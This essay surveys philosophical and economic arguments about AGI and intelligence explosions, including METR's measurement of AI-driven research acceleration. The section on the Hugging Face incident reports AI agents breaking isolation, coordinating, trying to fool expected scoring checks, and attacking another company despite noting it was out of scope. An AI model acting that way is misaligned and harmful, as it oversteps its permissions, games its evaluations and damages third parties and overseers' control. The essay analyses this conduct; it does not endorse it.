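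The robot in this example still walks about and hammers nails. Searle says that if a robot behaved just like a person in a wide range of situations, it would be rational to assume that it had a mind until we learned that a program was producing the behaviour. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything. But if he is right, no system can meet Hattiangadi's standard for AGI, that it should think like a human, just by running a program.

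### The octopus

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language, its marks or sounds, has no way to learn meaning.

In "Climbing towards NLU", Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how the second person will answer the first. One day it cuts the cable and sends the answers itself. Small talk goes well. When the first person describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", because the second person often said that. The first person may well be satisfied.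 But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help.

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, whereas the room in Searle's example passes every test. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's leading models give sensible advice when asked questions like this, so the prediction looks wrong for them.

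One reason is that the octopus had only two people's conversation to learn from, whereas English writing as a whole contains a great deal about bears, sticks and what happens when people hit things. Patterns in the words reflect how the things behave, so a system that predicts the words well can often predict what would work. This may or may not count as knowing what "bear" means.

The other reason is that developers no longer train their models on form alone. Bender and Koller use the term "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict strings of symbols. They imagine training one on all the Java programs on a public website, without running any program or showing the model any output, and argue that it couldn't learn what the programs do. But developers now let models run code and learn from the results, and they train many models on pictures as well as text, so that a model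 can match the word "coconut" to a photograph of one. The argument might still be true of a system trained only on text, but few of the systems that alarm people are trained that way.

### Bodily skill

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's fellow philosopher at Berkeley, thought that AI researchers had misunderstood skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people mostly act without consulting facts or rules. A carpenter's arm adjusts to the way the nail is going in, without any calculation of how hard to swing, because the carpenter has hammered many nails before. Dreyfus later called this know-how "skilful coping".

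Most AI programs of the time consisted of facts and rules that programmers had written out. Dreyfus objected that someone has to interpret a rule before applying it, and if that takes another rule, the process never ends. He also argued that it is impossible to list in advance which facts will matter. For example, a customer leaving a restaurant should pay the bill, but not if the building is on fire. People notice the fire without needing a rule about it, but nobody could write down every exception of this kind for a program.

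Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that beginners follow rules that experts no longer need. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. The sums kept his conscious reasoning busy, but he still held his own against a slightly weaker master.

Dreyfus, unlike Searle, made a claim about what machines could do, and he was largely right about rule-based AI. Programmers spent decades writing down common sense, and their programs still failed in situations nobody had foreseen. But his objection doesn't apply to a neural network, because nobody gives it rules for the skill, and often nobody can say afterwards how it gets its results. Such a network is closer to Dreyfus's account of expertise than to the programs he criticised. AlphaGo Zero's network chose strong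 moves even without a search, much as Kaplan did while adding numbers.

In 1992, in a new edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoided the problem with rules, but he raised another problem, that any set of examples fits many generalisations. People tend to choose the same ones because they have similar bodies, needs and upbringings, so a machine without these might generalise in ways that make no sense to us. Dreyfus and his brother illustrated this with a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that the US Army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on the photographs but failed in use. The photographs with tanks showed one kind of weather and those without showed another, and the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

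This objection does apply to systems that learn. For example, KataGo failed to detect the danger to a large ring of stones, a mistake no human expert would have made. But KataGo still beats almost everyone, so a machine can generalise strangely in some cases and still be superhuman overall. Training the tank detector on photographs from a wider range of days would also have given it a better chance of working.

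In Landgrebe and Smith's version of the objection, machines can never acquire practical intelligence because nobody could ever supply the relevant training data. By practical intelligence they mean an ability that operates below the level of consciousness, dominates human behaviour and underlies abstract thinking. But a machine can collect its own data by practising, as people do when they learn to ride a bicycle. No book explains riding well enough for a reader to get on and ride, and people learn instead by wobbling and correcting themselves.

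In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that a small drone called Swift had learned to race without any pilot explaining to it how to fly. It practised by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which the researchers corrected with measurements from real flights. It then raced against three human champions, who steered their drones using video from an onboard camera. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time. However, it had trained only for that course and, unlike the human pilots, hadn't learned to carry on after a crash.

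Swift's success counts against the claim that machines can't acquire practical skills at all, though it doesn't show that one machine could learn the full range of human physical skills.

Most definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks, so a clumsy machine could still qualify. The lack of a body matters for these tasks only if abstract thought depends on practical intelligence, as Landgrebe and Smith say it does. This may be true of people, but the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no bodies. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that those agents had learned from the writings of people with bodies. But then a machine can get enough of what it needs from text. AlphaGo Zero didn't even need text, though it learned only one game.

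### The Hugging Face incident

In 2021, language models seemed to have no intentions. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), a reply to the octopus argument, pointed out that a language model produces output only when someone prompts it, and that the intent usually comes from the human operator. The difference between models and people is less clear now that agents can work for days on one instruction. The most debated case is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

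OpenAI was running its models on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible to complete in the permitted way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the text the models wrote while reasoning.

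The agents had found a way to get the answers without doing the tasks. According to their written reasoning, they didn't just submit these answers because they expected the scoring software to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and the attack grew out of their attempts to find out how the scoring worked.

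Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 mentioned learning about the scoring or getting access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Many wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but few held back. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third asked the group whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea after a fourth objected that this would be social engineering.

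Hattiangadi and colleagues say that calling any of this "going rogue" is misleading if that implies intentions or moral responsibility. They call it reward hacking, which means performing a task in a way the designers didn't intend. Even a Roomba robot vacuum can do that. They hold OpenAI fully responsible, because it trained the models to be highly persistent, supervised them inadequately and removed many safeguards.

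OpenAI can be responsible whether or not its agents had intentions. If a dog bites a visitor, we may blame the owner without denying that the dog meant to bite. Reward hacking doesn't rule out intentions either, since a student who copies from an answer key exploits a flawed test on purpose. Calling behaviour "reward hacking" means that the designers wanted something else, but it doesn't explain how the behaviour came about.

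The Roomba comparison is weak for a similar reason. A hobbyist rewarded a Roomba for speed and penalised it for setting off its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Trial and error explains this completely, with no need to attribute beliefs to the Roomba. The agents' behaviour is much harder to explain without mentioning what they expected the scoring software to do.

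### Do the agents have goals?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. One is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. Another is to rely on its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to assume it has certain beliefs and desires and work out what it would rationally do given them. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a player who assumes it is trying to win will often guess correctly.

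Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational, a view explained in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024). The behaviour of the agents at OpenAI is well explained in this way. Someone who knew only that they were trying to score highly, and how OpenAI really scored them, would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. Someone who also knew about their mistaken expectation would have predicted that they would try to hide how they got the answers, as many of them did.

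The evidence for particular motives is weaker than the evidence for coordination, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its actions. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on an AI model to read the transcripts, and found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends taking talk of AI systems' goals literally. It defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to bring about, or as rankings of such states. It argues that, by these definitions, we have good reason to think many AI systems have both. It also argues that if we can't explain what a system does without treating it as an agent, this is at least good evidence that it is one, and that talk of its goals is more than a convenient way to describe a mechanism. *AI Wellbeing*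 (2025) argues that many other theories of belief and desire also allow language agents to have them, though a theory that requires internal workings like ours might not.

Searle would have rejected this. He said that any theory on which a thermostat has beliefs must be false, and we can predict what a thermostat will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees. Defenders of Dennett's view can reply that this supposition adds nothing to a simple description of how the thermostat works, whereas we can't predict what the agents did from any simple description.

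Hattiangadi gives her own reasons in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025). The argument starts with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose a speaker says this because she takes something in the window for an animal, but it is really a cricket bat. Most people would say that she has said something false, even if everyone listening thinks of the cricket bat, so what she said depends on what she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all language, since any word could have meant something else. The intention needn't be conscious, as long as the speaker's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

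They argue that language models can't have even this kind of intention. A model turns text into numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same numbers whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token. They conclude that if the model has any intentions, it intends to predict tokens, not to talk about bats.

The point about numbers is true only of the first step. As the text passes through the network, each layer adjusts the numbers for a word based on the words around it, so "bat" gets different numbers in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) surveys evidence that models also represent the likely goals and beliefs of whoever wrote a text, and that these representations influence what the models write next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that numbers, like words, have no meaning until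 someone interprets them. But the same seems true of signals between neurons, so they need to explain what gives those signals a meaning that the numbers can't have.

Their point about training is awkward for their own position. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task, not for predicting the next token. If training determines what a system's intentions would be about, an agent trained this way would intend to complete its tasks, if it has any intentions.

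Others are more cautious. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that referring to something with a word may require only the undemanding intention to use the word as other speakers do. They leave open whether models have this intention, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model's words could refer to things without the model intending them to, and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them.

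Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that language models are useful, and they accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. One of their examples is asking how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. On their view, the answer "take the F from Roosevelt Avenue and get off at West 4th Street" is meaningful when a New Yorker gives it but not when a language model produces it, although a traveller who follows the directions will arrive in either case.

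An autonomous system does need goals in a more modest sense. An agent that kept abandoning its aim, or whose actions worked against each other, couldn't finish a long task. Researchers can test for this kind of consistency without deciding what a belief is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether beliefs and desires predict models' choices in simple decision problems. If the choices were incoherent, no set of beliefs would fit them. The paper finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models.

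Hattiangadi and colleagues deny that the agents have "the intentions characteristic of human agents", which is a stronger requirement. They may be right, but hundreds of agents still pursued a shared aim for days and broke into another company's systems. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as a warning about losing control of AI, and their warning is based on what the agents did, whether or not they had minds.

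## Could AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace?

If hundreds of agents can work together for days to break into a company, they can also work together on AI research. Many forecasts of superintelligence depend on agents doing such research. Sceptics such as Hattiangadi argue that nobody knows how to build a machine more intelligent than humans, and doubt that our machines could build one either.

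AI systems might find out how to build better AI systems the way human researchers do, by relying heavily on trial and error. A researcher changes something in a training procedure, trains a model and keeps the change if the model does better. Nobody has to know beforehand which changes will work, and a machine can follow the same routine. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini language models write programs and other software tests them. AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations in Gemini's own training 23 percent faster, which shortened the overall training time by 1 percent. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

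I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, argued in 1965 that such a loop would lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes his argument. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. He wrote that this explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave people far behind.

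The conclusion doesn't follow as easily as Good thought. A machine that surpasses any one person might still be a worse designer than the thousands of people who built it, although its owners could make up for this by running many copies. More seriously, the improvements might shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than 22 percent better than the first. Good also gave no reason to think that each step would be quick.

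His argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent. Most current versions start earlier, with machines that can do AI research about as well as today's researchers.

### Objections from history

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, replied to Good in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that no human brain, out of billions, has ever designed anything smarter than itself. He argued that inventions come from the knowledge and tools a civilisation accumulates over centuries, and that a brilliant person cut off from civilisation would achieve very little. Chollet expected the same of a brilliant machine.

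But no company would cut its machine off from civilisation. The machine would start with most of what people have written, as well as the company's code and computers. It could also build on the work of other machines, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did.

Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and that their progress doesn't accelerate. Science, for example, produces better instruments and computers, which scientists use to do better science. Yet in his view physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although there were far more physicists in the later period. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so rapidly growing effort produces only steady progress.

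The philosopher David Thorstad developed this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), using a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad added that exponential growth in computing power often brings only steady improvement, as it has in chess and weather forecasting. He concluded that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters haven't provided the evidence it needs.

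The figures for chips can also support the other side. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase. If chips had been doing the research, and a chip with twice as many transistors did twice as much of it, the supply of research labour would also have grown about a millionfold. That is far more than the 18-fold growth the industry needed as ideas became harder to find. But people did the research, and better chips don't produce more people, so there was no explosion.

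AI research may not resemble chip design. Bloom and colleagues found that, relative to the progress it brought, research became harder much faster in the US economy as a whole than in chip design. The loop of AI improving AI therefore speeds up or fades depending on whether better AI supplies research labour faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe this contest with the equation

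dA/dt = kA^r

with these symbols:

- A is the capability of the AI systems, however one measures it.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A is growing at time t.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- r describes how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress.

If r is 1, doubling A also doubles the speed at which it grows, so every doubling takes equally long. This is ordinary exponential growth. More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r at 1.5, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about eight and a half months and the third takes six. In years, all the doublings together take

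1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + … = 1/(1 − 0.707) ≈ 3.4

so infinitely many of them fit into less than three and a half years. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, and passes every finite height before reaching it.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 48 months | No limit |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
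| 1.5 | 12 months | 3 months | 41 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 3 weeks | 24 months |

Ord explains where r comes from, using a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the researchers are human and their number stays the same, growth slows down. But if they are AI systems, and A measures how efficiently they use computing power, then doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes the simple one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

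Authors define r differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, while much of the literature defines it as λ/β and calls it the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.3 by Ord's definition and 1.6 by the other. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, because both give a value above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

Curves like these have fitted real data before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to about two thousand years of estimates of the world's population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population on that day was a little over 8 billion. The curve had matched much of human history quite well, probably because more people had more ideas, which allowed them to feed still more people. Ord cites a finding by the economist Michael Kremer that the population's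 growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. The pattern ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an AI system's capability to become infinite. But an equation can be accurate for long enough to matter before it eventually fails, as this one was for population.

### Why the curve needn't reach infinity

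The asymptote depends on the exact form of the equation. If r is even slightly above 1, the equation produces an asymptote, so economists who use it often treat growth faster than exponential as if it always led to one. Ord shows that it needn't. For example, the equation

dA/dt = A log A

has the solution A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every moment. Ord thinks that AI research might follow such an equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each of them became slightly more productive as the others multiplied.

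Ord's more important correction is that each cycle takes time. In all these equations, any improvement speeds up research at once. In reality, researchers have to find an improvement, use it in a new system and put that system to work before it can help them find the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

To see the difference, take dA/dt = A² with A starting at 1. The equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement arrives only once per unit of time, A instead goes through the values

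1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

and so on. However steep the rule, A can't become infinite by any particular date, because there have been only finitely many steps by then and each one added a finite amount.

To reach an asymptote, the generations have to get shorter quickly enough. An infinite series of generations lasting 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on takes only two years in total. If they instead last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, although slowly. Ord proves that no amount of improvement per generation can make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. If they shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each generation is enough to reach infinity.

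Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations of AI systems can come arbitrarily close to zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs for leading models can take three months or more. Improving the software around a model takes much less time, while an improvement that needs a new chip factory takes years.

This correction is less reassuring than it may sound, because the difference between infinite and three-million-fold growth in capability would hardly matter to a government trying to keep up with AI. In practice, the correction means forecasters should ask how long each cycle takes and how much it adds, since a single value of r doesn't give them either.

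Ord also points out that these models mostly describe growth in efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers but doesn't make each one more intelligent. Real systems might do better, since they could improve both. Thorstad's point about disappointing returns is relevant because, if each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed amount to what a company's systems can achieve, a 10,000-fold gain adds that amount only about 13 times.

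### What could slow the loop down

Chan and colleagues, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, assess whether the loop would speed up in practice. They concentrate on software because a company can use better software almost immediately. They estimate that if AI systems became as good as top researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. The companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this workforce would then grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

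They weigh this against several sources of friction, beginning with diminishing returns. They cite estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. If r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years.

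The estimates are uncertain, as Chan and colleagues say, because AI companies were hiring researchers and buying computers at the same time, and it is hard to tell from past data how much progress came from each. The simple growth equation also becomes implausible soon after the point they describe. For any r above 1, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time to the asymptote. If this took 18 months, the equation predicts infinite capability two months later. So something would have to slow progress around then, and might well do so earlier.

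Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. Researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and a million new researchers would have to share the same computers. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow that much. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict much about large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

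Data could also run short, but this would be less of a problem in AI research than in many fields, because an agent can produce its own data by changing a program, running it and measuring the result.

Some tasks may also resist automation. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and people still do the remaining tenth at the old speed, research goes only ten times faster. Automating nine-tenths of what is left would raise this limit to a hundred times. The outcome depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But they have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much those tasks will matter.

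Long training runs are a different kind of bottleneck, because adding researchers can't make a three-month run finish sooner. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

Researchers have concluded that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, but that AI had not yet improved research productivity enough to start one. This conclusion is reasonable, though the evidence is thin. Most of it comes from models that assume AI does all the research, so measurements of what is happening now are at least as informative.

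### What the companies measure

Public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic has published figures on how much its models contribute. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

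More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and staff surveys aren't much better evidence. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made employees about four times as productive, Redwood Research asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also used a survey to support its view that the risk from a previous model automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that this survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

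Chan and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents that can run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Even a steep rise in the share of work that AI completes, like the one at Anthropic, is hard to interpret, because researchers choose what to hand over. As they learn which requests an agent can manage, the share can rise even if the agents don't improve.

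### METR's study of Anthropic

These figures all measure how much work AI does, while the growth equation concerns whether AI is improving faster as a result. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the study, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. The journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work.

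The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

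METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

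This surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. The newest models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further progress hard to measure.

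Outsiders have to take METR's word for its most important finding, the conclusion about AI's role. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the information from helping other AI developers, which may well be a good reason. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version of that report, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

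Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

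### How much faster are the researchers?

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. Computing power didn't grow any faster than before, so the algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, then

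pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computers takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI is now multiplying the researchers' labour by about ten. Informal estimates by Anthropic staff put it at about twelve, though these have the same weakness as the surveys.

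Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, calls it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Her calculation can also support a more sceptical view. If ten times as much labour has only doubled the pace, labour isn't the main thing holding progress back. On the same assumptions, doubling the pace again would take more than four times as much labour as now, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI may be able to supply that labour, since Chan and colleagues expect a fully automated workforce to grow a hundredfold over months or years. But if experiments turn out to matter more than labour, far more labour would be needed.

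Comparing two periods also can't show that the acceleration is compounding. If AI coding tools had doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, METR would have found the same figure as it would at the start of an explosion. Telling the two apart requires measuring the pace at several later dates. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no other change in the pace. He thinks the newer internal models rule this out, because adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is some evidence of continuing acceleration, but both figures are well within the range METR considers plausible.

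The pace of AI progress has also jumped before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. That change was nearly as large as the one METR found, and people caused most of it. A second jump could have a similar cause, but it would have to be in addition to the first, because METR's baseline period began at about the time of the earlier jump.

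### When might AI take over the research?

Some forecasters expect it to happen in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on AI research. If that trend continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of the year. Both dates are earlier than mid-2028, when Chan and colleagues' extrapolations had months-long projects being automated. Mowshowitz adds that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about an intelligence explosion.

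Todd's extrapolation doesn't independently support METR's conclusion, because his data also came from Anthropic. If the 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth than the 1.9 for Anthropic, dates based on Anthropic's figures alone may be too early. OpenAI's target is a little later. It said in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, though OpenAI has more information about its own progress than any outside forecaster has.

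METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. Todd's extrapolation requires AI to go from there to nearly full automation in little more than a year. That would be very fast, and the trend may not last, since staff presumably handed over the easiest work first.

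## How far above human ability could a machine go?

Even if AI systems take over AI research, their progress might level off. It would be surprising if they stopped improving at the human level, because evolution shaped the brain under restrictions that have little to do with thinking. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the adult brain has to run on about 20 watts, which our ancestors had to get from food. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, while signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A large data centre can draw a gigawatt, as much as 50 million brains, though computers use far more energy than brains do for many tasks.

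Machines that overtook people in the past didn't improve more slowly once they had done so. AlphaGo Zero kept improving long after it had passed the program that beat Lee Sedol. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. AIXI sets a theoretical maximum, but it is so far above anything a computer can run that it doesn't show where real systems will stop.

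### More work or new abilities?

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with computing power. Such systems can take in and produce information faster, think faster, remember more, move from one computer to another, make exact copies of themselves and share what they learn. Some only let a system do more of the same work, while others let it do things no person could.

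Copying an AI system mostly produces more of the same ability. A thousand copies of a competent accountant can do a thousand sets of accounts, but none is better at accounting than the original. Falling computing costs have a similar effect. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

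Copies can also work together, as the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem did by dividing up the work and passing on ideas. Pooling helps less with questions of judgment, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters average their estimates. If each one's errors have variance σ², and any two forecasters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average's error is

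σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance to 55 percent of σ², and averaging a million reduces it only to 50 percent. Exact copies with the same information have a ρ close to 1, so averaging their forecasts barely reduces the variance. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question which problems a group of AGIs could solve that its members couldn't solve alone.

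Speed is harder to classify, because a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person can do a year's reasoning in less than four days, but a person could reach the same result in a year. Finishing first can still decide a contest. Thinking for longer can also improve the result, as search did for AlphaGo Zero. Today's language models benefit less, since according to Genewein and colleagues their performance levels off fairly soon as they get more time to think.

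A larger memory brings new abilities. People can keep only a handful of things in mind at once, while current models can take in several books in seconds. A doctor with a puzzling patient can't recall every published case, so they may never connect the two that would explain the symptoms. But the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, cited by Genewein and colleagues, sees a possible drawback. People can exchange information only slowly, which forces them to compress what they know into general concepts. A machine without this limit may never need to form such concepts, or may form very different ones.

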